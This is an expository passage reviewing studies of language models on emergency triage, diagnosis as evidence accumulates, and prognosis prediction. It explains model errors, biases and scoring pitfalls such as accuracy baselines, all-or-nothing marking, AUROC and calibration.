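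Claude was the most balanced model at predicting admission. It identified about 75% of admitted patients (its sensitivity) and correctly predicted discharge for about 76% of the others (its specificity). Qwen had higher sensitivity, about 79%, but a specificity of only 57%. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of admitted patients.

A model's bias on one question doesn't indicate its bias on another. GPT-5 Thinking rated patients as slightly more urgent than the doctors did, but when it was wrong about admission, it would usually have sent the patient home.

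### Urgent messages from epilepsy patients

Urgency is hard to judge even with only two labels. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues at Mass General Brigham had six models sort 503 online messages from patients at an epilepsy clinic into urgent and non-urgent. Five neurologists independently labelled each message, and the majority label was the main practical reference.

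OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B had the highest accuracy, 90.3%, while GPT-5 had 80.9%. But the reported rates imply that only 60 of the messages were urgent. GPT-OSS 20B missed 26 of them, and GPT-5 missed one:

| | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26 of 60 | 23 of 443 | 90.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 60 | 95 of 443 | 80.9% |
| Calling every message non-urgent | 60 of 60 | 0 of 443 | 88.1% |

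A program that never raised an alarm would therefore beat GPT-5 on accuracy. But GPT-5 is the better choice for a first screen that a nurse then checks, because finding 25 additional urgent messages is worth 95 unnecessary reviews.

Moura Junior and colleagues stress that five of the six models missed no urgent messages when all five neurologists agreed. That is encouraging, but it covers only 13 urgent messages, and unanimous cases are presumably the easy ones. The neurologists disagreed on almost a quarter of all messages, even though they had trained together on 50 others.

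### Newer models on urological emergencies

Nedos and colleagues tested models from 2025, so some of the poor results may be out of date. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six newer systems in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. They wrote 50 vignettes in Chinese about ten kinds of urological emergency and submitted each to every model three times. Two urologists sorted the 900 replies into three levels: go to the emergency department now, book an outpatient visit, or watch and wait at home.

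Overall accuracy was 89.1%, ranging from 80.7% for Claude to 94.0% for Qwen, though no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each model recognised at least 93% of the emergencies, and four recognised all of them. The models were less accurate at distinguishing cases that needed an outpatient visit from those suited to home observation.

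This is much better than the Thessaloniki result, but the task was also much easier. It had three levels, ten conditions and tidy descriptions, and half the vignettes were emergencies, so always advising the emergency department would have scored 50%. Earlier models also scored well on written vignettes. *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o and two other models of that year made the right urgent-or-not decision on 92% of 48 vignettes, about the same as primary care doctors. Progress in the models therefore probably explains little of the gap between 59% and 89%.

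In the urology results, Kimi and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, resemble the invented models A and B. Each got 133 of 150 replies right, with weighted kappas of 0.912 and 0.906 respectively. Kimi undertriaged nine times and overtriaged eight, while Ant Afu undertriaged four times and overtriaged 13.

One of Claude's errors worried both urologists. The vignette described a 58-year-old man with diabetes, a low fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly and needs urgent surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and advised a routine appointment "today or tomorrow".

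Models sometimes gave unsafe advice even when they chose the correct triage level. For a man with a trapped, swollen foreskin, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly recommended the emergency department, but they also gave detailed instructions for him to push it back himself, which both urologists judged unsafe.

Cai and colleagues also cite a harsher test, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, of OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but undertriaged 51.6% of the emergencies in the test. In borderline cases, it tended to give less urgent advice when a relative played down the symptoms.

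### One added detail

Philip Jarrett and colleagues examined how other details can change which patients a model prioritises. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes their experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers took records from two American emergency departments and paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival. Only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose which of the two to treat first. When given neutral clinical information, all three chose the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance.

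The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor switched the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label caused harmful shifts in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

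Stigmatising phrasing worsened triage more than neutral phrasing did, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Part of that difference may come from medical facts rather than tone, because the phrasings can describe medically different patients. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". An effect of those facts would still be concerning, because injecting heroin raises the risk of serious infection and is a poor reason to give a patient lower priority.

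The experiment has the unusual strength of using patients' outcomes as its reference standard, so a model can't score well by copying a triage nurse's prejudice.

Gender can also affect triage, at least for some symptoms. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency department but 6.7% of young women, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly. The gap disappeared at age 65. The models favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension for young women, while still listing a tumour as a possibility for men. This condition is a build-up of pressure around the brain that is most common in women of childbearing age. The diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't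 justify treating the same symptoms as less urgent. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, with 30 trials per group, so the size of the effect may differ for other symptoms.

### Notes written after triage

It is hard to keep information from later in the visit out of tests built on old records, a flaw that Srirag and colleagues warn about. Their survey covers 46 papers, only five of which concern triage. Of all the papers surveyed, 24 used old records, 21 used simulated or synthetic data, and one collected data alongside live care. None reported a system in use in an emergency department.

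Old records can leak the answer because they show which questions the nurse chose to ask and which measurements she chose to take. The Thessaloniki vignettes avoid the worst of this because they contain only information recorded at triage. But vital signs were missing mostly for patients who were clearly not very ill, so a missing value was still a clue that the case was less serious.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared triage from completed records with triage during a conversation. It used 425 American emergency records, spread about evenly over the five triage levels. Given the full record, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, reached kappas between 0.59 and 0.70. The researchers then used simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, based on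 the same records, and asked the models for a triage level after the first four turns and at four later points. Every model did worse at all five points than with the full record, and giving the models more of the conversation did not significantly improve their results.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because the models had the entire conversation by the end. Three clinicians read 50 of the conversations and reached kappas of about 0.9, so the evidence was there. The best model on those 50 reached 0.295. (Kappas that high are unusual for triage, and the simulated patients may have been clearer than real ones.)

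The models seemed to base their answers on the patient's opening complaint. Deleting later parts of the conversation hardly changed their scores, while deleting the first four turns did. Claude and GPT could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked to, but the models did not use this evidence well when choosing a triage level. In the four open models, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on. The pattern was similar in 50 conversations written by clinicians.

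### Why a short list did not help

Choosing from a fixed list avoids problems of wording and format, but it doesn't make the judgement any easier. The number of labels is also a poor guide to how hard a classification task is. In Thessaloniki, Claude matched the doctors more often when choosing among 15 destinations than among five levels of urgency. Many destinations follow almost directly from the complaint. For example, a patient with a painful eye goes to ophthalmology. Judging urgency requires weighing several facts together, and the two destinations defined by severity were among Claude's worst.

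Some of the difficulty may come from the prompt. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models with nurses on 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. Kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that took the model through triage in structured steps reached the top of that range. The prompt mattered more than the model's size or design. This is consistent with BRIDGE's finding that a general request for step-by-step reasoning rarely helps, because the structured prompt supplies the steps of a known protocol instead of asking the model to devise its own. A hospital could write such a prompt in an afternoon, so the Thessaloniki scores probably understate what those seven models could do. Consistency would still be a problem, as repeated runs gave substantially different answers in 23%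 of the German cases.

The reference standard, a doctor's rating, also limits the score. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) cites studies in which staff assigned the correct ESI level only about 30% to 50% of the time. The Thessaloniki doctors had regular training and may have done much better, but the study has no independent second rating of the patients. In some of the 40% of cases where DeepSeek's rating differed from the doctor's, a second doctor's might have differed too.

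## Diagnosis as information accumulates

A triage nurse makes one decision from the first few facts, but the doctor who takes over has to work out what is wrong and revise the answer as results arrive. Early on, the doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's problem, and uses it to choose tests. By the end, one condition usually stands out and becomes the final diagnosis.

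Models are good at naming the final diagnosis when they have all the examination findings and test results. How well they produce an early differential is much less certain, because researchers score differentials so differently that the same list can count as a total failure in one study and a success in another.

### One answer or a list

When Mrs Adler arrives with breathlessness, fever and low oxygen, she could have pneumonia, influenza, a blood clot in the lung or heart failure. After the X-ray and blood tests, only pneumonia is still likely. Diagnosing it is then close to structured classification, because the known diseases form an implicit list of options, only one answer is right, and the evidence supports it.

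A differential diagnosis is a list of possible conditions, while a final diagnosis names one. Ten candidate conditions allow ten possible final diagnoses but 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 possible lists. Some conditions belong on the list because they are likely and others because missing them would be dangerous, and two good doctors may disagree about which to include. Researchers can check a final diagnosis against a biopsy or the patient's later course, but the reference standard for a differential is usually an expert's opinion.

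Limited evidence also limits how often any single answer can be right. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same findings as Mrs Adler, and 50 have pneumonia, 20 influenza, 20 heart failure and 10 a clot. A perfect diagnostician who must name one condition will say pneumonia every time and be right for 50 of them. In the earlier notation, the best possible accuracy is the average across patients of the highest p(y | x), and new test results usually raise it by adding to *x*. An early score of 50% could therefore reflect either weak evidence or poor reasoning.

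### Twenty-one models on 29 stepwise cases

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case opens with the patient's history and then adds symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. Along the way, the model answers questions about the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis and management, plus some miscellaneous reasoning questions. Each prompt contains everything that came before, including the model's own answers.

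The questions are "select all that apply". Medical students matched each model's free-text answer to the manual's options and gave full credit only if an answer included every correct option and no incorrect one. The team ran each case three times per model, which produced 16,254 responses.

Rao and colleagues count any answer that is not fully correct as a failure. Failure rates were highest for the differential diagnosis, often above 80%, and lowest for the final diagnosis, with testing and management in between. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, states more starkly that every model failed the differential more than 80% of the time and got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time.

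The researchers also compared the types of question by accuracy, taking all the models together:

| Question type | Accuracy relative to choosing tests |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | +13 points |
| Miscellaneous reasoning | +8 points |
| Management | +5 points |
| Choosing tests | 0 |
| Differential diagnosis | −8 points |

Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors preserve uncertainty and refine their list, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

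The models had some help in reaching their good final scores. They received the next batch of information even after failing the differential, so an early mistake did not limit what they learned later. In a hospital, doctors who don't consider a clot in the lung may not order the scan that would find it.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The models did worse on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis, by more than 70 points when measured by failure rate but by only 21 points when measured by accuracy. These figures can both be correct only if the accuracy score gives partial credit for a partly correct list.

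The study's summary score, PrIME-LLM, confirms this. It plots a model's accuracy on the five question types as a five-pointed chart, then divides the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With the accuracies *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>5</sub> in order around the chart, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (a<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>a<sub>3</sub> + a<sub>3</sub>a<sub>4</sub> + a<sub>4</sub>a<sub>5</sub> + a<sub>5</sub>a<sub>1</sub>) / 5

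A model with an accuracy of 0.20 on differentials and perfect scores on everything else would score (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.45 on differentials, even though it gave a fully correct differential less than one time in five.

All-or-nothing marking has this effect because one wrong option fails the whole question. If a model judges each option correctly three times in four, its chance of getting all six right on a six-option question is about 0.75<sup>6</sup> = 0.18. It would fail such a question about 82% of the time, whereas a final diagnosis requires only one such judgement.

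Suppose Mrs Adler's case offered six options: pneumonia, influenza, a clot in the lung, heart failure, anaemia and a panic attack. The answer key accepts the first four. Here are three possible answers under three scoring rules:

| Model's differential | Fully correct? | Options judged correctly | Includes the true diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, influenza, clot | No | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Pneumonia only | No | 3 of 6 | Yes |
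| All six | No | 4 of 6 | Yes |

The first answer is clearly the best, but all three fail under the strictest rule and pass under the most lenient. The second is an example of the premature collapse that worries Rao and colleagues, and the third has the opposite fault. A failure rate counts both faults the same way, so we can't tell from it which fault models tend to commit.

Most of the 70-point gap therefore probably comes from marking lists as all or nothing. The smaller gap still matters, because the differential had the lowest accuracy across the models as a group. It could reflect weak reasoning, thin evidence or reasonable disagreement with the manual's list. Doctors' scores on the same questions would help to distinguish these explanations, but no doctors took the test, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study for that comparison.

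The models could also have done better with other settings, because the researchers left optional reasoning modes off and did not let models search the web. But the cases are public, so some models may have seen them in training.

### 104 difficult cases in three steps

Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, used a more lenient scoring rule and got the opposite ranking. They gave 22 models 104 complex cases adapted from the teaching rounds of Clinical Problem Solvers, a medical education group. At each of three steps, the model had to give a primary diagnosis (its single best answer) and a differential. Each got a point if it named the true condition or a closely related one.

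| Information available | Best primary-diagnosis accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| History, vital signs and physical examination | 42.2% | Claude 3 Opus |
| Basic blood tests and first imaging added | 55.9% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Specialised tests and advanced imaging added | 83.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

At the third step, GPT-4o had the best differential diagnosis score, 92.2%. Differentials score higher than primary diagnoses here because a list gives the model several chances to include the right answer. In the MSD cases, however, each additional diagnosis on the list could lose it the mark.

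The specialised tests added 27 points, about twice as much as the basic ones. Part of the rise comes from the way Dinc and colleagues arranged the cases, which ensured adequate support for the true diagnosis by the last step but not necessarily at the first. An unusual disease may be impossible to identify from a history and an examination, so 42.2% could be close to the best anyone could do. This study had no comparison with doctors either.

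Models can sometimes diagnose accurately from the initial information. Two of the researchers wrote 60 cases of common conditions with small departures from the textbook picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 98.3% of the primary diagnoses right from history and examination alone, and adding basic test results raised that to 100%.

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, found the same contrast between two diseases. They tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung condition, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage. For the rare disease, test results raised accuracy from 32% to 71% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 36% to 79% for ByteDance's Doubao. For COPD, accuracy was between 82% and 93% at every stage. In the rare-disease cases, the models often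 ignored negative findings, such as a normal test result that should have ruled a condition out.

The average score for early diagnosis therefore depends heavily on which diseases the researchers chose. A hospital that mostly sees common conditions could get much better early suggestions than the 42.2% implies, though doctors would most want a second opinion on rare diseases.

Dinc and colleagues used a language model to do the marking. Its marks for the final diagnosis matched those of medical residents in 93% of 390 checks, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the rise between steps.

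### Emergency patients at Beth Israel

Teaching cases leave out much of the mess of a real record. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) included a test on real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Science* published the latest version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. That version included 76 patients instead of 79, and the results changed by three points at most.

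The team randomly selected patients whom the hospital had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and two experienced internal medicine doctors read the same text from the record at three points. Each time, the model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors then scored each list from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant it contained the true diagnosis or something very close.

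| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

This is better evidence on early diagnosis than either set of teaching cases, because doctors faced the same task with the same information. The scorers also did not know whose list they were reading. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

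o1's lead was largest at triage, where it found the diagnosis for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. By admission its lead over the same physician was only two patients. The *Science* version reports significant differences only at the first two moments. This result is hard to square with the idea that models are especially weak when information is scarce.

The scores may have converged partly because of the text that o1 and the comparison doctors were given. Brodeur and colleagues report in the earlier version that the triage data included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. The later data included the emergency doctor's reasoning and then the ward doctor's assessment and plan, so a reader at admission could often have found a colleague's likely answer in the notes. The comparison is fair because o1 and the doctors had the same notes, but o1's 81.6% partly measures how well it could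 recognise a good diagnosis that someone else had already written down.

A physician who blogs as allenlimd argues, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that the scoring favours long lists. Another experiment in the same paper supports this concern. On 143 published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, an early version of o1 included the right diagnosis somewhere in its list 78.3% of the time, but put it first only 52% of the time. The five-item limit reduces the problem for the emergency patients without removing it, because a doctor who wrote down two likely conditions would have had fewer chances than a model that wrote down five. (The post describes the 67.1% as the share of cases with the right diagnosis at the top of the list, but it could be in any of the five places.)

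Choosing tests raises the same difficulty. The early version of o1 picked the correct next test in 87.5% of the journal cases. But allenlimd points to one plan that listed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The plan still earned the middle mark, "helpful", even though a hospital would have to pay for all those tests and the patient would have to undergo them.

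It may be more useful to score an early differential by whether it includes the conditions a doctor must not miss. Brodeur and colleagues did this on 18 teaching cases, using only the triage information. An early version of o1 listed a median of 92% of those conditions, not significantly more than doctors or the older GPT-4 did. With so few cases, a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected.

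The emergency experiment also tested only part of an emergency doctor's job. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors often decide who needs care first, where patients should go and what to do immediately, and may not need the exact diagnosis. The comparison doctors were not emergency specialists and could not see or question the patients. The study left out everyone the hospital sent home.

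### 2,400 abdominal cases, then and now

In the Boston test, people had already chosen the examinations and ordered the scans. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, had models make those choices as well. They built a simulation from the records of 2,400 emergency patients at the same hospital, all with abdominal pain and one of four conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis.

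The model began with the history of the illness and could request a physical examination, laboratory tests or scans. It received only what it requested. In a second version, the researchers gave it all the relevant information at once. They kept the descriptions of what the scans showed but removed the radiologists' conclusions from the reports, because those conclusions often named the diagnosis.

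| Model | Full information | Had to request information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

All three are open models from 2023, because data rules at the time kept the researchers from sending the records to companies such as OpenAI. Four doctors with full information averaged about 89% on a subset of 80 patients, 16 to 25 points above the models.

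The models often skipped tests that guidelines require, and they handled the information they did have badly. Changing the order of the same findings changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points, and models typically did best with the history and just one type of test. More information should raise the best achievable accuracy, so a model that gets worse with it has a problem with reading or reasoning rather than a lack of evidence.

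Hager and colleagues asked the models for a diagnosis without giving them a list to choose from. Meditron, a medical model that they tested only with full information, got many cholecystitis cases wrong by answering "gallstones", a common cause of the condition, without mentioning inflammation. Wu and colleagues later turned the same 2,400 cases into one of the classification tasks that contribute to BRIDGE's high score for diagnosis and prognosis. Their prompt supplies the history, examination and scan reports and names the four permitted answers. A model that would otherwise have answered "gallstones" will almost certainly choose cholecystitis from that list. GPT-4o scored 92.5% on this version, which shows that it can sort completed work-ups into four groups. That score would be a poor estimate of how often it could diagnose a new patient with abdominal pain, who might have none of the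 four conditions.

Newer models have closed most of the gap on the original cases. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports full-information scores of 85.1% for GPT-5 and 90.1% for DeepSeek-V4. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which has about an eighth as many parameters as the Llama 2 model that Hager and colleagues used, scored 81.6%. Prompts and marking may differ between the studies, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

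Requesting information no longer has to lower accuracy either. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DxEvolve, which lets an open model plan its investigations, request results and consult its own notes on earlier patients. With the strongest models, DxEvolve reached 90.4% accuracy on the 80 patients whom the doctors had also diagnosed, compared with the doctors' 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. The doctors had all the information from the start, whereas DxEvolve had to request it.

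However, DxEvolve's notes came from other patients in the same collection, who all had one of the four conditions. The notes could therefore have narrowed the possible diagnoses, much as a printed list would. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing DxEvolve on patients from a Chinese hospital who had a liver abscess or a urinary infection, neither of which appears in the notes. It beat the original step-by-step method by 17.1 points on these patients, and 4.5 of those points came from the notes. On 400 of the abdominal cases, its average gain was 11.2 points, of which 9.1 came from the notes. The notes therefore seem to help more when the patient has a condition they cover.

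Progress looks much slower on a wider range of patients. Shen and colleagues also tested the models on ER-Reason, where they had to give the final diagnosis using real emergency department notes. GPT-5 scored 33.7%, and DeepSeek-V4, the best of their models on the abdominal cases, scored 24.0%.

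## Predicting death, readmission and length of stay

BRIDGE combines diagnosis and prognosis in one stage score, but models do much worse on the prognosis tasks, where they predict whether a patient will die in hospital or how long the patient will stay. GPT-4o averages 85.8 on the seven diagnosis tasks and 62.7 on the four prognosis tasks.

High accuracy on a prognosis task is poor evidence of predictive skill. On one of BRIDGE's two mortality tasks, a program that predicted survival for every patient would probably beat all the leading models. Measures of how well a model ranks patients by risk are more informative. General models do reasonably well on these measures when predicting death but poorly when predicting readmission and length of stay, where models trained on a hospital's own past patients have a clear advantage.

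### Building a prediction task from old records

To build a prognosis task, researchers choose a moment in the patient's stay, keep only the information available by then, and look up what happened later. For Mrs Adler, the input could be her admission note, and the correct answers could be "survived" and "3 to 7 days". Researchers don't have to label the cases by hand, because the hospital has already recorded who died and when the other patients went home.

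These outcomes are more objective than a doctor's opinion, but they depend on more than the patient's illness. Mrs Adler might stay two extra days because nobody can collect her at the weekend. If doctors save a patient who arrived close to death, that patient counts as a survivor, even if it was sensible to predict on arrival that they would probably die.

BRIDGE's two English prognosis tasks come from van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. Public admission notes are scarce, so the team reconstructed them from discharge summaries. They kept only the sections with information a doctor would have at admission, such as the main complaint, medical history, current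 medication and physical examination. This gave them 48,745 notes of about 400 words each.

Some of these supposedly early sections still contained phrases such as "patient deceased", which the team filtered out. Subtler hints may remain, because the summary's writer already knew how the stay had ended.

The length-of-stay task has four possible answers: under 3 days, 3 to 7 days, one to two weeks, and more than two weeks. The four groups add up to 43,609 patients, exactly the number of survivors in the mortality task, so the researchers seem to have left out everyone who died. A hospital planning its beds on the day of admission can't leave these patients out, because it doesn't yet know who will die.

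Wu and colleagues built the other two tasks themselves from Brateca, a Portuguese-language collection of more than 70,000 admissions to ten Brazilian hospitals. They used notes from the day of admission, which avoids most of the hindsight problem, and added the patient's age, sex, skin colour, weight and height. In one task the model predicts whether the patient will stay more than seven days, and in the other whether the patient will survive.

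### Always answering "survives"

When few patients die, a program that always answers "survives" is highly accurate but useless. The accuracy from always giving the most common answer is called the majority-answer baseline.

In the data that van Aken and colleagues prepared, 5,136 of 48,745 patients died, so the baseline for mortality is 89.5%. For length of stay, always answering "3 to 7 days" gives 37.0%. BRIDGE uses 1,000 test cases for each task, and the baselines should be close to these figures if the cases have a similar mix of outcomes. The zero-shot accuracies below come from the leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain:

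| | MIMIC-III mortality | MIMIC-III length of stay | Brateca mortality | Brateca stay over 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 89.5 | 37.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 35.7 | 83.0 | 61.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.9 | 30.9 | 81.9 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 83.1 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.1 | 41.9 | 93.8 | 74.8 |

None of the 16 highest-ranked models on the leaderboard reaches 89.5 on MIMIC-III mortality. On length of stay, the best of the 16 scores 42.2, about five points above the baseline, and GPT-4o scores slightly below the baseline.

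The Brateca scores look better, but we can't judge them without knowing how common each outcome was. If 6% of the patients died, a program that always predicts "survives" would score 94, about the same as Gemma's 93.8. Brateca isn't limited to intensive care, so its death rate is probably lower than MIMIC-III's, which would make its baseline higher. GPT-4o's 83.0 could easily be below that baseline too.

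Gemini scored 32.9 on MIMIC-III mortality, well below the 50 or so expected from guessing at random between two answers. It probably predicted death far too often. If 105 of the 1,000 patients died, at most 105 of Gemini's roughly 671 errors could have been missed deaths, so it must have predicted death for at least 566 of the 895 survivors. Badly formatted answers can't explain the low score, because BRIDGE replaces them with random labels.

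As with GPT-5 and the epilepsy messages, a model that scores below the baseline may still be useful. If Gemma had correctly identified 50 of the 105 deaths and raised 74 false alarms, it would have made 55 + 74 = 129 errors, for an accuracy of 87.1%, which is below the baseline. But 40% of the patients it flagged would have died, compared with 10.5% of patients overall, and a doctor would want to know which patients it had flagged. Gemma could also have reached 87.1% by finding no deaths and raising 24 false alarms, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two happened.

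Models trained specifically for prediction can also have high accuracy without identifying any deaths. *PyHealth 2.0* (2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for clinical prediction, reports results for six trained models on a MIMIC-III mortality task. Five have the same accuracy, 89.67%, and an F1 score of zero, as happens when a model predicts survival for every patient. The sixth identified some of the deaths and had an F1 of 0.12, but its accuracy was only 82.4%, so ranking the models by accuracy would put it last.

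### Ranking patients and estimating risk

A model can give each patient a risk score instead of a yes-or-no prediction. Researchers can then check whether it ranks patients correctly, regardless of the alarm threshold the hospital later sets.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of deaths a model catches against the share of survivors it wrongly flags at each risk threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

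AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a model gives risks of death of 0.30 and 0.12 to two patients who died, and 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05 to three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The patient at 0.30 ranks above all three survivors and the patient at 0.12 above two, so five pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 5/6 = 0.83. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the same model would predict survival for all five patients, including the two who died.

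AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. A program that always answers "survives" also gets 0.5, because it gives every patient the same score. The six PyHealth models scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so even the one that found some deaths was barely better than chance at ranking patients by risk.

If a hospital needs the actual risks, the model must also be calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match how often the outcome happens. Among 100 patients with a predicted readmission risk of 20%, about 20 should return. Halving all of a calibrated model's predictions would leave its ranking and AUROC unchanged, but the hospital would then expect half as many readmissions as it got. Conversely, if 10% of patients die and a model gives everyone a risk of 10%, its average prediction is right, but it doesn't rank patients at all, so its AUROC is 0.5.

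Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the prediction will be used. A nurse with time to phone 20 patients after discharge needs a good ranking, while a manager estimating how many beds will be free on Friday needs good calibration. BRIDGE prompts models for only a label, so its results lack the graded risks needed to check either property properly.

Asking a chatbot for a percentage may not solve this. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a study of mortality in heart failure, warns that generative models can make confident but incorrect predictions, and that their outputs may change with the wording of the prompt. If rephrasing the question moved a patient's estimated risk from 10% to 30%, the estimate wouldn't be usable.

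The MIMIC-III admission notes contain information that helps predict which patients will die. HyperAI's *Mortality Prediction On Clinical Admission* lists AUROCs of 81.1% for BERT, 82.6% for BioBERT and 84.0% for CORe, three small language models from van Aken and colleagues' work. BERT is an early general model, and BioBERT is a version of it with extra training on medical articles.

CORe starts from BioBERT and adds a training step that teaches it how illnesses tend to turn out. The researchers show the model a passage from the admission part of a record and one from the discharge part, and train it to tell whether they belong to the same patient. Half of the pairs are mismatched. They also pair descriptions of symptoms with descriptions of outcomes from articles and case reports. They then train the model on patients whose outcomes are known. The added step seems to help, though BERT was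 only about three points behind without it.

### General models and hospital-trained models at NYU Langone

NYU Langone Health, a large hospital group in New York, has run the clearest test of whether general models can make these predictions. In 2023 its researchers published NYUTron, a language model that uses doctors' notes to predict readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, other illnesses and refused insurance claims. NYU Langone Health reports that it trained the model on ten years of records and uses it in its hospitals. The researchers worked with notes partly because conventional prediction models need data arranged in tables, and preparing those tables has made the models hard to use in real time.

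Much larger general models have appeared since then, which raises the question of whether a hospital still needs its own. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with Lang1, a new family of models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters. The Lang1 models were trained on 80 billion tokens of NYU Langone records mixed with 627 billion tokens of internet text.

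The ReMedE benchmark draws on 668,331 notes and has five tasks: predicting readmission within 30 days, predicting death within 30 days, predicting length of stay, coding a patient's other illnesses, and predicting whether an insurer will refuse a claim. The researchers tested models zero-shot and after fine-tuning (further training on past cases with known answers).

In zero-shot tests, both general and specialised models did badly on four of the five tasks, all except mortality prediction, with AUROCs from 36.6% to 71.7%. The lowest score is worse than chance, which is 50%.

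After fine-tuning, the one-billion-parameter Lang1 model did better than the general models in both comparisons:

- It improved AUROC by 3.64% to 6.75% over general models that were up to 70 times larger and had also been fine-tuned.
- It improved AUROC by 1.66% to 23.66% over zero-shot models up to 671 times larger.

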